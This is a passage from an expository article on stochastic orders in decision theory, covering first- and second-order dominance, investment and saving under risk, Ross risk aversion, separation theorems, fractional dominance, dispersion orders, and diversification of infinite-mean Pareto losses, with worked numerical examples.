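These results count against both expected utility and rank-dependent utility as descriptions of behaviour. In both models, a lottery's value depends only on the distribution of the prize, so merging two tickets with the same prize changes nothing. In Birnbaum's alternative, people weigh the branches of a lottery as they see them, and splitting a branch raises its total weight. The worsened lottery has two high prizes and one low one, while the improved lottery has one high prize and two low ones, so the worsened lottery looks better. *Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance as Salience Effects* (Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster, 2015) explains the same splitting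 effects with a modified version of salience theory, in which people overweight the outcomes that stand out.

Dominance can also be hard to see in a portfolio. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two tickets pays £1. A heads ticket costs £1, a tails ticket costs £2, and a person spends £100 on 20 heads tickets and 40 tails tickets. Buying 40 heads tickets and 20 tails tickets would give the same distribution of winnings for £80, leaving £20 for more tickets. The original choice is therefore dominated, although the person never sees the two distributions side by side. *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance* gives exact conditions under which such choices are dominated, and uses them to compare violation rates across many experiments on attitudes to risk.

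### Better assets and smaller investments

Even someone who obeys both orders does not necessarily invest more in a better asset or less in a riskier one.

An investor has 100 to divide between a safe asset and a risky one. The safe asset returns zero, and the risky asset returns −50% or 400% with equal probability. The investor's relative risk aversion, −Wu″(W)/u′(W), is 3 at every wealth W, so the marginal utility u′(W) is proportional to W⁻³.

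If the investor puts in α, wealth will be 100 − 0.5α or 100 + 4α. At the best α, one more unit invested costs as much in the bad case as it gains in the good case:

0.5 × (100 − 0.5α)⁻³ = 4 × (100 + 4α)⁻³.

The cube of the ratio of good to bad wealth must therefore be 8, so good wealth must be twice bad wealth. This gives α = 20, with final wealth of 90 or 180.

If the gain rises from 400% to 1,350%, the new asset first-order dominates the old one. The cube of the ratio of good wealth to bad wealth must now be 27, so the ratio is three and the best investment falls to 13.3. Final wealth is 93.3 or 280. The investor is better off, because the certainty equivalent rises from about 114 to 125, but uses part of the improvement to reduce the loss in the bad case.

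The opposite can happen with a spread. Replacing the gain of 1,350% with an equal chance of 400% or 2,300% leaves the mean unchanged. The certainty equivalent falls to about 120, as it must for a risk-averse investor, but the best investment rises to 14.8. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1971) pointed out in *Increasing risk II*, a sequel to their article defining increasing risk, that investors can put more money into an asset when it is riskier.

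The table also includes an investor with relative risk aversion 1, which corresponds to the utility function log W. This investor reacts as one would expect.

| Excess return is −50% half the time, otherwise | Best investment, relative risk aversion 1 | Best investment, relative risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 400% | 87.5 | 20.0 |
| 1,350% | 96.3 | 13.3 |
| 400% or 2,300%, equally likely | 93.2 | 14.8 |

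### Conditions that exclude reversals

Let w be the investor's initial wealth and R the excess return. The derivative of expected utility with respect to α is E[h(R)], where

h(r) = r·u′(w + αr).

E[h(R)] is zero at the best investment. If a change in the asset raises E[h(R)] at the old α, the investor puts in more, and if it lowers E[h(R)], the investor puts in less. A first-order improvement therefore increases the investment if h is increasing, and a mean-preserving spread reduces it if h is concave.

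With W = w + αr for final wealth, the slope of h is

h′(r) = u′(W) + αr·u″(W).

When r is negative, both terms are positive or zero. When r is positive, the gain αr is smaller than W, so the slope cannot be negative if relative risk aversion, −Wu″(W)/u′(W), is at most 1. An investor who meets this condition therefore never invests less in an asset because it has improved in the first-order sense.

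The second derivative is

h″(r) = α(2u″(W) + αr·u‴(W)).

The sign of h″ depends on the third derivative of utility. A person is prudent if u‴ is never negative, meaning that marginal utility is convex. Relative prudence is −Wu‴(W)/u″(W). If a person is prudent, h″ cannot be positive when r is negative. If their relative prudence is also at most 2, h″ cannot be positive when r is positive either, so a mean-preserving spread never makes them invest more.

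Menegatti and Peter (2022), in *Changes in Risky Benefits and in Risky Costs*, prove both conditions as cases of one theorem that also covers insurance, a firm's output and hedging. They explain the second condition by two opposing effects. A spread makes the risky asset less attractive, so the investor moves towards the safe one. But a prudent investor also wants more wealth when risk goes up, and investing more adds to wealth when the return is good. If relative prudence is at most 2, the second effect does not outweigh the first.

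That wish is easiest to see in saving. Suppose a person with utility log x in each of two years earns 50 this year, can save at zero interest, and will receive A or B as income next year. If next year's income were certain to be 50, the person would save nothing. The best amount to save is about 1.0 if next year's income is A and 7.8 if it is B. Saving equates marginal utility this year with expected marginal utility next year, and a spread raises the latter because marginal utility, 1/x, is convex. *Alternative Approaches to Comparative nth-Degree Risk Aversion* (2020) cites a long line of work that includes the general result that a mean-preserving spread of future income raises saving if and only if the person is prudent.

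If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, relative prudence is γ + 1, so both conditions on investment reduce to γ ≤ 1. The investor with relative risk aversion 3 has a relative prudence of 4 and fails both. The conditions are stricter than necessary for any particular asset, because they replace the gain αr with all of W. For γ = 3, h is increasing as long as αr is at most half of initial wealth, and concave as long as αr is at most all of it. This is why the example needs gains of several hundred per cent. An investor with γ = 3 who could never gain more than half of initial wealth, under either the old or the new asset, would not invest less after an improvement.

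The same reasoning makes reversals even less likely for insurance. Suppose a customer would have wealth w₀ after paying a premium c for full cover. If the customer instead keeps a share k of the loss L and pays only to insure the rest, their wealth is w₀ + k(c − L). This is the investment problem with k as the amount invested and c − L as the excess return. The customer can gain at most the premium saved. If w₀ is 95 and c is 5, a spread in the loss never makes a prudent customer buy less cover unless relative prudence exceeds 40.

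When a loss becomes larger in the first-order sense, Menegatti and Peter's condition is again relative risk aversion of at most 1. A customer who meets it buys at least as much cover, provided the premium per unit of cover stays the same. An insurer would normally charge more for a larger loss because its mean is larger, and the higher price could lead the customer to buy less.

Another approach is to find the changes in an asset that lead no risk-averse investor to hold more of it. Let S(y) be the expected excess return when all returns above y are set to zero. A risk-averse person's marginal utility is decreasing, so it is a mixture of step functions that each equal 1 up to some threshold and 0 above it. E[h(R)] is therefore a weighted sum of the values of S, with nonnegative weights. If a change does not raise S(y) at any y, E[h(R)] cannot rise for any risk-averse investor.

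Rothschild and Stiglitz believed that this condition was necessary as well as sufficient. Gollier and Kimball (2017) explain the mistake in *New Methods in the Classical Economics of Uncertainty*. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the asset pays its usual excess return or exactly the safe return. This halves E[h(R)] for every investor and every α, so it is still zero at the same α and nobody changes their investment. But it also halves S. For the asset that returns −50% or 400%, S rises from −25% to −12.5% at every threshold between the two returns. So the condition fails even though no investor takes more risk.

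The weighted sum of the old values of S is zero at the old best investment, and it remains zero when every value is multiplied by the same number m. It is therefore enough that

S_new(y) ≤ m·S_old(y) for every y and some constant m.

In 1995 Gollier proved that this condition, which he called central dominance, is necessary and sufficient. In the coin example it holds with m = ½.

**Searching.** A person who can turn down bad outcomes may even gain from a spread. Chateauneuf and colleagues consider a risk-neutral shopper who pays for each price quote and stops when a quote is low enough. Suppose each quote costs 5. If prices are 40 or 60 with equal chances, the best plan is to wait for 40, which takes two quotes and costs 40 + 10 = 50 on average. If prices are 20 or 80 with equal chances, the best plan is to wait for 20, and the average total is 30. For every search cost, a mean-preserving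 spread in prices leaves the shopper at least as well off. Whether the shopper also searches longer depends on the kind of spread, and so does the effect of a spread on the size of an investment.

### Comparing more and less cautious people

We can also hold the risk fixed, change the person, and ask whether a more cautious person chooses a less spread-out payoff. The usual measure of caution, due to Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, is absolute risk aversion, −u″(x)/u′(x). If one person's absolute risk aversion is higher than another's at every wealth, the first will pay at least as much as the second to remove a risk completely.

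This does not extend to partial insurance. Suppose that a person's wealth is 20 with probability ½, 50 with probability ¼ and 150 with probability ¼. An insurer offers to replace the 50 or 150 with a certain 100, for a premium of 2 payable in every case. Without the premium, the offer would reverse a mean-preserving spread. Someone with utility √x accepts, because expected utility rises from 7.066 to 7.071. Someone with relative risk aversion 3 refuses, although this person is more risk-averse at every wealth level. The premium lowers the worst outcome from 20 to 18, and that matters more to them than removing the risk between 50 and 150.

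Ross (1981), in *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large*, proposed a stricter comparison for such cases. A person with utility v is more risk-averse than a person with utility u in this sense if some number λ satisfies

v″(x)/u″(x) ≥ λ ≥ v′(y)/u′(y) for all wealth levels x and y.

The two wealth levels can differ, so the condition compares the benefit of removing risk at one level with the cost of a premium at another. In the example, v″/u″ is about 0.00012 at a wealth of 100 and v′/u′ is about 0.0011 at a wealth of 20, so no λ satisfies the condition.

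An alternative is to keep the Arrow–Pratt measure and restrict the insurance. Chateauneuf and colleagues report that the more risk-averse person accepts the insurance whenever the less risk-averse one does, if the uninsured position, ignoring the premium, is a monotone increase in risk over the insured one. The offer in the example doesn't qualify because it removes risk only from the upper half of the outcomes.

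Seo and Hadar (1990) show in *Ross' measure of risk aversion and portfolio selection* that Ross's measure may not give the expected result about investment when "riskier" means a mean-preserving spread.

When investors can choose any payoff they can afford, the convex order gives a clear answer about what they end up with. Beiglböck, Muhle-Karbe and Temme (2018), in *Utility Maximization, Risk Aversion, and Stochastic Dominance*, extend a result of Philip Dybvig and Yajun Wang to markets with continuous trading. They assume that the market is complete, meaning that trading can produce every payoff that depends on the market's future, and that absolute risk aversion does not rise with wealth for at least one of two investors. The less risk-averse investor's final wealth then has the same distribution as

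(the more risk-averse investor's final wealth) + (a constant that is at least zero) + ε,

where ε is fair noise given the more risk-averse investor's wealth. The less risk-averse investor accepts more spread in exchange for a higher mean.

The result can fail when markets are incomplete. Beiglböck and colleagues compare a cautious investor with relative risk aversion 0.9 and a bolder one with 0.3, who each start with wealth 1. They add a branch with a probability of 1% to a simple market. In this branch the price of the risky asset first halves, and then a very favourable investment becomes available. The bolder investor has lost more by then and has less to invest. In the best outcome the cautious investor ends with about 21.7 and the bolder one with about 6.6. The cautious investor therefore has the higher chance of very large wealth, which is impossible under the formula with fair noise.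 They also show that for investors with constant relative risk aversion, adding a single branch of arbitrarily small probability can overturn the result in any market with finitely many outcomes.

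## Comparing risks with different means

The convex order ranks only risks with equal means, and first-order dominance cannot rank two risks whose distribution functions cross. Many ordinary choices involve risks that neither order can rank. Insurance narrows the spread of a person's wealth but also lowers its mean, because the insurer charges more than the average claim. Shares usually have a higher average return than a savings account, but also a wider spread. Two closely related orders can rank some pairs that differ in both size and spread.

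### One order for losses and one for payoffs

For losses, the increasing convex order takes as its test functions all functions that are both increasing and convex. X ≤icx Y when

E[φ(X)] ≤ E[φ(Y)] for every increasing convex function φ.

An increasing convex φ describes the harm from a loss to someone who prefers smaller losses and dislikes risk, so X ≤icx Y means that every such person finds Y at least as bad as X. For payoffs, Y second-order stochastically dominates X when E[u(X)] ≤ E[u(Y)] for every increasing concave u, which means that every risk-averse person who prefers more to less likes Y at least as much as X.

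Y second-order dominates X exactly when −Y ≤icx −X, as Guan, Huang and Wang (2024) recall in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*. This holds because the increasing concave functions are exactly the functions u(x) = −φ(−x) with φ increasing and convex.

Thresholds are again enough for the test. For risks with finite means, X ≤icx Y exactly when Ψ_X(w) ≤ Ψ_Y(w) for every w, where Ψ is the stop-loss function, the expected amount above the threshold. This is the test for the convex order without the condition on the means. For payoffs, the matching quantity is the expected amount by which the payoff falls short of w,

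E[max(w − X, 0)] = Ψ_X(w) + w − E[X],

and Y second-order dominates X when this is no larger for Y than for X at every w. If the means are equal, the term w − E[X] is the same for both risks. The two tests then compare the same functions, and each reduces to the convex order, with the less spread-out risk as the better payoff and the smaller loss.

The convex order can rank two risks only if their means are equal. For example, a payoff uniform between 1 and 2 second-order dominates a sure payoff of 0, since it is always at least 1, but the convex order cannot rank them because their means are 1.5 and 0.

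The ranking also depends on whether the amounts are payoffs or losses. If they are payoffs, C (50 or 70) second-order dominates B (20 or 80), but if they are losses, the increasing convex order does not rank the two. C has the higher mean loss, 60 against 50, so a risk-neutral person would rather face B, while someone who cannot survive a loss above 70 would rather face C.

As the first section showed, replacing two risks with their mirror images reverses a comparison of their size but not of their spread. Second-order dominance combines the two comparisons, so mirroring the risks gives a different order, which is not simply the reverse. For this reason, Menegatti and Peter use second-order dominance for an uncertain benefit and the increasing convex order for an uncertain cost. They say economists have rarely studied the choice of insurance cover separately because they commonly believe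 it is the investment problem in another form. The two problems share their algebra, but the same change in distribution has different effects because a loss is a cost and a return is a benefit.

X ≤icx Y exactly when the expected shortfall of Y is at least that of X at every level. This means that the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes, the worst 10%, or any other share is at least as large under Y as under X. A normal payoff second-order dominates another normal payoff exactly when its mean is at least as high and its variance is no larger.

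Guan and colleagues use these averages to show when adding to a payoff makes it worse. Suppose a person holds W and also receives Z. If Z has a mean of zero or less given each value of W, then W second-order dominates W + Z, by the reasoning behind the noise coupling. Guan and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough, namely that for every x, Z averages zero or less over the outcomes in which W is at most x.

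Suppose A pays 40 or 60, and Z is −10 when A pays 40 and +10 when A pays 60. The mean of Z is positive when A pays 60, so the stricter condition fails. The weaker condition holds because Z averages −10 over the outcomes where A is at most 40, and 0 over all outcomes. Every risk-averse person prefers A to A + Z, which pays 30 or 70. The proof relies mainly on the fact that W + Z averages no more over its own worst tenth of outcomes than over the tenth where W is lowest. Z averages zero or less over the tenth where W is lowest.

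### Larger and then more spread out, or the other way round

The increasing convex order contains nothing beyond size and spread. The separation theorem states that, for risks with finite means, X ≤icx Y exactly when some risk Z satisfies

X ≤st Z ≤cx Y,

so that one can make X larger and then more spread out to reach Y. The same is true of the opposite sequence, in which some risk Z satisfies

X ≤cx Z ≤st Y.

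A loss of 40 or 60 with equal chances has a mean of 50, and a loss of 30 or 90 with equal chances has a mean of 60. The table lists four ways to get from the first loss to the second.

| First step | Intermediate loss | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| larger | 50 or 70 | more spread out |
| larger | a certain 60 | more spread out |
| more spread out | 20 or 80 | larger |
| more spread out | 30 with probability ⅔, 90 with probability ⅓ | larger |

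The first and third are the natural routes. Adding 10 to both outcomes gives 50 or 70, and then widening the gap around 60 gives 30 or 90. Alternatively, widening the gap around 50 first gives 20 or 80, and then adding 10 gives 30 or 90. The other two come from the proof.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. The expected value of an increasing convex function rises after a first-order increase in the loss or a spread, so either change makes the loss larger in the increasing convex order.

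For the other half, suppose that Ψ_X is nowhere above Ψ_Y. Let Z = max(X, c), which raises every loss below the floor c to c, with c chosen so that E[Z] = E[Y]. (If X and Y already have equal means, no floor is needed.) Z is never below X, so X ≤st Z. The stop-loss function of Z at w is the larger of Ψ_X(w) and E[Y] − w. Both are at most Ψ_Y(w), the first by assumption and the second because max(Y − w, 0) is at least Y − w. Since Z and Y have equal means, Z ≤cx Y. In the example the floor is 60, which gives the certain loss in the second row.

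Spreading first is harder. Z must now keep the mean of X, and its stop-loss function must lie on or above Ψ_X. Z ≤st Y also requires that the gap Ψ_Y − Ψ_Z never increase. Suppose Y has a smallest possible value x₀. The construction follows Ψ_X up to x₀, then the straight line from there that just touches Ψ_Y, and then Ψ_Y from the point of contact onwards. In the example, x₀ is 30, Ψ_X(30) is 20, and the line touches Ψ_Y at 90, so its slope is −⅓. The slope of a stop-loss function is minus the probability of exceeding the threshold, so Z is 90 with probability ⅓ and 30 otherwise, as in the last row.

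This construction starts from a smallest value, which a normal risk does not have. Alfred Müller used it in 1996 to prove both halves of the theorem for non-negative risks. His method for making X larger first works for every risk with a finite mean, but his method for spreading first does not. In October 2026 Su and colleagues gave a construction for the remaining risks. When Y has no smallest value, they begin with a curve whose slope at each threshold w is minus the smaller of P(X > w) and P(Y > w), so Z is never more likely than Y to exceed a very low threshold. A tangent to Ψ_Y then joins this curve to Ψ_Y. Makowski had already proved the theorem in 1994 by couplings and approximation, but the new proof gives the intermediate risk explicitly.

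Su and colleagues also correct a proof of the coupling result for the increasing convex order. The result is that X ≤icx Y exactly when some coupling satisfies E[Ŷ | X̂] ≥ X̂, so for any value of the first loss, the second is at least as large on average. Müller and Ludger Rüschendorf had derived this in 2001 by first making X larger and then adding fair noise.

The argument can fail in the example. Let Ẑ always be 60, and let Ŷ be 90 when X̂ is 40 and 30 when X̂ is 60. Ẑ is never below X̂, and Ŷ averages 60 given Ẑ, so each step holds. But Ŷ is 30 when X̂ is 60, because X̂ carries information about the noise that Ẑ does not.

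Su and colleagues avoid the problem by spreading first. They add fair noise to X̂ to get Ẑ, which has the same average, and then add only non-negative amounts. The older argument also works if the noise is independent of X̂ given Ẑ, so the error is minor.

### Pairs on which risk-averse people disagree

A loss equally likely to be 10 or 80 has a lower mean than one equally likely to be 40 or 60, 45 against 50, but a wider spread. Their stop-loss functions cross at a threshold of 20, where both equal 30. The loss of 40 or 60 has the higher value below 20, and the loss of 10 or 80 has the higher value between 20 and 80, so neither loss is larger in the increasing convex order. A risk-neutral person would prefer the loss of 10 or 80 because its mean is lower. A very risk-averse person would prefer the loss of 40 or 60 because its worst outcome is 60 instead of 80. People whose disutility from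 a loss l is e^(cl) prefer the loss of 40 or 60 when c is above about 0.009.

More generally, neither order can favour the risk with the worse mean, even if the means differ only slightly and the other risk is much more spread out. This is because risk-neutral people belong to both groups and look only at the mean.

Models based on mean and standard deviation compare risks with different means using the extra mean a person demands for each unit of standard deviation. Liu and Meyer (2017), in *The Increasing Convex Order and the Trade–off of Size for Risk*, point out that expected utility has no such rate, because economists have no agreed measure of size or of risk, only partial orders for each. They propose to infer the trade-off from a person's indifference between risks.

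Suppose the two losses fall on a property worth 100. One leaves 40 or 60 and the other leaves 20 or 90. The payoff of 20 or 90 is larger in the increasing convex order, so everyone who prefers more and likes risk would choose it. By the separation theorem, we can get from 40 or 60 to 20 or 90 in two steps, first spreading 40 or 60 to 15 or 85 and then adding 5 to both outcomes. For a risk-averse person who is indifferent between the two payoffs, the added 5 exactly compensates for the spread. If that person has constant relative risk aversion, the coefficient is about 0.43. A person with utility √x, whose coefficient is 0.5, prefers 40 or 60.

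The indifference of one person then predicts the choices of others. Let Y be larger than X in the increasing convex order, let a person with utility u be indifferent between them, and let a second person, with utility v, be more risk-averse in the strong sense of Ross that the previous section described. Ross's condition supplies a number λ for which the function g = v − λu is decreasing and concave. So −g is increasing and convex, and is one of the test functions for the order. Hence

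E[g(Y)] ≤ E[g(X)].

Since E[u(Y)] = E[u(X)], adding λu to both sides gives E[v(Y)] ≤ E[v(X)]. Anyone more risk-averse in Ross's sense than the indifferent person chooses X, and anyone less risk-averse in that sense chooses Y. Liu and Meyer apply the result to buying insurance and to self-protection, which means spending money to make a loss less likely.

The weaker Arrow–Pratt comparison is enough when the distribution functions of two payoffs cross only once. Chateauneuf and colleagues note that the distribution functions of the utilities a person gets from the payoffs then also cross once. If that person is indifferent between the payoffs, the utilities have equal means, so one is a spread of the other. A more risk-averse person dislikes this spread because their utility is a concave function of the first person's. For example, the distribution functions of the payoffs 40 or 60 and 20 or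 90 cross once, and a person with a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 0.43 is indifferent between them. Everyone with a higher constant coefficient therefore prefers 40 or 60. Ross's condition matters when the functions cross several times, as in the previous section's example of partial insurance.

The same conflict between size and spread arises in saving. More spread in next year's income leads a prudent person to save more, but a higher expected income is a reason to save less. The previous section's saver, who has utility log x, saves about 7.3 if next year's income is 20 or 90 and 1.0 if it is 40 or 60, although the first expected income is 5 higher. Light and Perlroth (2019), in *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders*, knew of no earlier stochastic order that could settle such cases. They obtain higher saving for people who are prudent enough, meaning that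 marginal utility stays convex after one subtracts its value at the highest attainable wealth and then takes the square root.

### Widening or narrowing the group that has to agree

Second-order dominance requires the agreement of everyone who prefers more and never likes a risk. Some people do like some risks. Someone with a target to meet may take a gamble that offers a chance of reaching it, and many people both buy insurance and gamble. Müller, Scarsini and colleagues (2017), in *Between First- and Second-Order Stochastic Dominance*, therefore define a continuum of orders with a parameter γ between 0 and 1. Y dominates X at order 1 + γ when E[u(X)] ≤ E[u(Y)] for every increasing utility function with

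γ·u′(y) ≤ u′(x) whenever x ≤ y.

Marginal utility may rise with wealth, but never to more than 1/γ times its level at any lower wealth. When γ = 1, it cannot rise at all, so u is concave and the order is second-order dominance. When γ = 0, there is no limit on the rise, and the order is first-order dominance. Between these values, a smaller γ allows for people with a stronger taste for some risks, so the order ranks fewer pairs of risks.

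The test on distribution functions requires that, at every amount t, the area between them up to t where they are in the wrong order is at most γ times the area up to t where they are in the right order. For C over B, the right-order area of 15 comes before the wrong-order area of 5, so C dominates B at order 1 + γ if γ is at least ⅓.

A person whose marginal utility is 1 up to 70 and 3 above 70 is indifferent between B and C. A person whose marginal utility rises more steeply at 70 would choose B.

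One can also get from B to C by moving probability. Half of the probability moves up from 20 to 50, which raises the mean by 15, and half moves down from 80 to 70, which lowers it by 5. The loss is a third of the gain and comes higher in the distribution. Mao, Wu and Hu (2022), in *Further properties of fractional stochastic dominance*, recall that if Y dominates X at order 1 + γ and both have finitely many outcomes, then X can be turned into Y by a sequence of moves in which each loss is γ times the gain below it, followed by a first-order improvement. This is another separation theorem, with γ as the exchange rate between gains low in the distribution and losses high up.

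The relaxed first-order dominance of an earlier section also allows C to dominate B from γ = ⅓, but it uses only the total areas. This matters when the wrong-order area comes first. Compared with a payoff of 40 or 60, a payoff of 30 or 90 is worse between 30 and 40, an area of 5, and better between 60 and 90, an area of 15. It dominates in the relaxed sense at γ = ⅓, but it does not dominate at order 1 + γ for any γ, because no area in its favour lies below 40 to offset the 5. Someone with utility min(x, 40), who has no use for more than 40, is risk-averse, so dominance at order 1 + γ requires this person's agreement for every γ, while relaxed dominance does not.

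The orders with γ below 1 cannot rank two different risks with equal means. When the means are equal, the two areas over the whole line are equal, so one can be at most a fixed fraction of the other only if both are zero. Adding any fair noise to a payoff, however small, therefore gives a payoff that these orders cannot compare with the original.

Azmoodeh and Hür (2023), in *Generalized Families of Fractional Stochastic Dominance*, avoid this by letting γ rise with the amount t. For a certain 50 against A (40 or 60), the right-order area reaches 5 at t = 50, and the wrong-order area then grows to 5 at t = 60. A γ that is 0 up to 50 and rises in a straight line to 1 at 60 is just enough for the certain 50 to dominate. The drawback is that one now has to choose a whole function, and this one suits little besides this pair.

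Huang and colleagues (2020) interpolate between the two orders differently, by putting a lower limit on absolute risk aversion instead of limiting the rise in marginal utility. Many familiar utility functions satisfy both conditions, so preferences alone don't determine which rule to use.

Mao, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Characterizing Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance by Invariance Laws*, instead choose a rule by whether its rankings still hold when a person carries other risks. They consider all rules that set a continuous lower limit on the ratio of marginal utilities at a lower and a higher wealth. Only the rule with γ, where this limit is constant, preserves every ranking both when one adds an independent risk, such as uncertain income from elsewhere, and when one multiplies by an independent positive risk, such as an exchange rate. The rule of Huang and colleagues does not always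 preserve rankings under multiplication. But if two distribution functions cross only once and the rule does not rank them, it still will not rank them after an independent risk is added.

All these orders rank fewer pairs than second-order dominance does. To rank more pairs, one has to remove some risk-averse people from the group that must agree. Laudagé and Liebrich (2025), in *When Risk Defies Order*, repeat Leshno and Levy's example of a choice between a sure $1 and a 99% chance of $1 million. Second-order dominance does not rank the pair, because someone with no use for more than $1 prefers the sure dollar. Ranking this pair would mean removing the most cautious people.

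In other pairs the obstacle is too little caution. Laudagé and Liebrich compare these two lotteries:

- a 25% chance of winning $1 million, and otherwise nothing
- a 75% chance of winning $400,000, and a 25% chance of losing $100,000

They consider it reasonable to prefer the first, which cannot lose money. But its mean is $250,000 and the second's is $275,000, so second-order dominance cannot favour it. Following work by Jack Meyer from 1977, they restrict attention to people who are at least as risk-averse, at every level of wealth, as a reference person with utility v. For this group, Y dominates X exactly when v(Y) second-order dominates v(X).

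If the reference person has constant absolute risk aversion, a coefficient of 0.000011 per dollar is enough for the first lottery to dominate. Someone with wealth of $90,000 and a relative risk aversion of 1 has about that much absolute risk aversion. Expected shortfall can rank the lotteries differently. The worst 31.25% of outcomes in the second lottery average exactly zero, so expected shortfall favours the first lottery only when it averages over a smaller share of the worst outcomes.

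Light and Perlroth use another way to exclude people who are nearly risk-neutral. They compare a sure 500,000 with a 55% chance of 1,000,000, where the gamble again has the higher mean. They scale utility so that u(0) = 0 and u(1,000,000) = 1, and include only people for whom (1 − u(x))^(1/α) is convex, with α = 1.152. This function is 1 at zero and 0 at a million, so by convexity it is at most ½ at 500,000. Hence 1 − u(500,000) is at most ½ to the power 1.152, which is 0.45. This means u(500,000) is at least 0.55, the expected utility of the gamble, and everyone in the group takes the sure amount. With α = 1, the condition is ordinary concavity and the order is second-order dominance.

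Each of these orders depends on a judgement about whose tastes to ignore. Some also fit badly with other tools, such as measures of the capital that a firm should hold. Laudagé and Liebrich look for capital measures that respect the orders with a reference person. For many reference utilities outside the exponential family, no useful measure exists, and the only one left tends to be the worst possible loss.

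### Taking the difference in size out first

We can also compare two risks by spread alone, whatever their means, but we must first remove the difference in size. There are several ways to do this.

The simplest way to compare risks with different means is to subtract the mean from each and apply the convex order, so that Y is more spread out than X when X − E[X] ≤cx Y − E[Y]. Actuaries use this comparison to describe hedges, calling Z a risk reducer for X if X + Z is less spread out, in this sense, than X + E[Z]. Adding Z can reduce risk without making everyone better off, and it can make everyone better off while increasing risk. For example, if A pays 40 or 60 on a coin flip, adding a second copy settled by the same coin raises the payoffs to 80 or 120. Everyone who prefers more to less is better off, although the distance from the mean doubles. Insurance priced above the average claim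 reduces risk but leaves a risk-neutral person worse off.

For positive amounts, one can instead divide by the mean and compare X/E[X] with Y/E[Y] in the convex order. This is called the Lorenz order, after the Lorenz curves that economists use to describe incomes. One income distribution is less spread out than another in this order when, for every p, the poorest fraction p of its population receives at least as large a share of total income as in the other.

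The dispersive order, which the statisticians Peter Bickel and Erich Lehmann introduced, uses no mean at all. Y is more dispersed than X when the distance between any two quantiles is at least as large for Y as for X:

G⁻¹(q) − G⁻¹(p) ≥ F⁻¹(q) − F⁻¹(p) for all p < q between 0 and 1.

These methods can give different results for the same pair of payoffs. One example is A and a payoff of 185, 195, 205 or 215 with equal chances. The second payoff has mean 200 and is D from an earlier section (A plus or minus 5) with 150 added to every outcome.

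| Method | A | Second payoff | More spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | −10 or 10 | −15, −5, 5 or 15 | second payoff |
| Divide by the mean | 0.8 or 1.2 | 0.925, 0.975, 1.025 or 1.075 | A |
| Distance between the 20% and 30% quantiles | 0 | 10 | second payoff |
| Distance between the 40% and 60% quantiles | 20 | 10 | A |

The last two rows give opposite results, so the dispersive order does not rank the pair. The first two rows give opposite rankings because the added 150 affects only one of them. Subtracting the mean removes any fixed sum, so the 150 has no effect. Dividing by the mean removes any change of scale, such as a change of currency, but adding a fixed sum makes the same fluctuation smaller relative to the mean. Whether a swing of 10 should count as less when the average is 200 than when it is 50 depends on what the comparison is for.

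If the dispersive order ranks two risks with finite means, the convex order ranks them the same way once their means are subtracted. Suppose Y is the more dispersed risk and both are shifted to a mean of zero. The quantile of Y minus that of X then never falls as the level rises, and it averages zero, so it changes sign at most once, from negative to positive. This single crossing implies the convex order. The monotone increases in risk of the previous section are the case in which the means are already equal. It also follows that a payoff second-order dominates another if it is less dispersed and its mean is at least as high.

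The dispersive order also applies to risks with no mean to subtract, such as a Cauchy risk. Doubling every outcome of a Cauchy risk doubles all the distances between its quantiles, so the doubled risk is more dispersed.

Chateauneuf and colleagues describe a proportional version for incomes, due to Albert Marshall, Ingram Olkin and Patrick Moyes. It applies the dispersive order to logarithms and so compares the ratios between quantiles. This version does not rank the two payoffs in the table either, because A has the larger ratio between the 40% and 60% quantiles (1.5 against about 1.05) but the smaller ratio between the 20% and 30% quantiles (1 against about 1.05).

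## Diversification, and why infinite means change the answer

Diversifying means spreading a fixed total exposure over several risks instead of putting it all on one. The standard argument for it uses the convex order and applies when losses have finite means. When the means are infinite, first-order dominance can provide an argument against diversifying.

### An average against a random pick

Suppose X₁, …, Xₙ are losses and θ₁, …, θₙ are positive weights that add up to 1. A diversified insurer bears the weighted average

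S = θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ.

A concentrated insurer bears one of the losses in full. To keep the comparison fair when the losses have different distributions, Vincent picks this loss, R, at random, choosing Xᵢ with probability θᵢ independently of the loss amounts. If all the losses have the same distribution, R has that distribution too, and the comparison is between an average and a single loss.

With finite means, S ≤cx R. To prove it, fix the amounts of all the losses. Only the choice is then uncertain, and the mean of R over the choice is S. Jensen's inequality, applied to the choice alone, gives for every convex φ

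φ(S) ≤ E[φ(R) | X₁, …, Xₙ],

and averaging over the losses gives E[φ(S)] ≤ E[φ(R)]. So R is S plus fair noise, and the noise is the gamble on which loss comes up. The proof does not need the losses to be independent, but their dependence decides how much diversification achieves. If the losses always equal one another, S and R are the same.

Take two independent losses, each 0 or 100 with equal chances, and weights of one half.

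| | Mean | Variance | Chance of some loss | Chance of a loss above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss | 50 | 2,500 | 50% | 50% |
| Average of two | 50 | 1,250 | 75% | 25% |

The average is 0, 50 or 100 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The gap between the two stop-loss functions rises linearly from 0 at a threshold of 0 to 12.5 at 50, then falls linearly back to 0 at 100. The area under its graph is 625, half the fall in variance, as the variance formula requires.

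Neither position first-order dominates the other. The average is more likely to exceed any threshold below 50, and less likely to exceed any threshold from 50 up to 100. Averaging ten such losses reduces the variance to 250 but raises the chance of some loss to 99.9%. Pooling therefore helps an insurer that cannot bear a loss above 50, but not one that cannot bear any loss.

Whether a person prefers to diversify therefore depends on risk aversion. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* that an expected-utility maximiser prefers more even weights for all independent, identically distributed payoffs with finite mean if and only if the utility function u is concave. Payoffs like those above are enough to show that this preference implies a concave u. Averaging two of them moves half of the probability from the two outer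 amounts to their midpoint, so a person who always prefers the average has a concave u, by the argument used earlier for weakly risk-averse people.

### Pareto losses with infinite mean

A Pareto loss with tail index α is always at least 1, and it exceeds any x ≥ 1 with probability x^(−α). This probability falls more slowly as x grows when α is smaller. The mean is the area under the probability of exceeding x, plotted against x. That area is 1 plus the area under x^(−α) beyond x = 1, which is finite if α is above 1 and infinite if α is 1 or less.

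Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that for independent Pareto losses with the same index α ≤ 1, any weighted average exceeds every threshold at least as often as a single loss:

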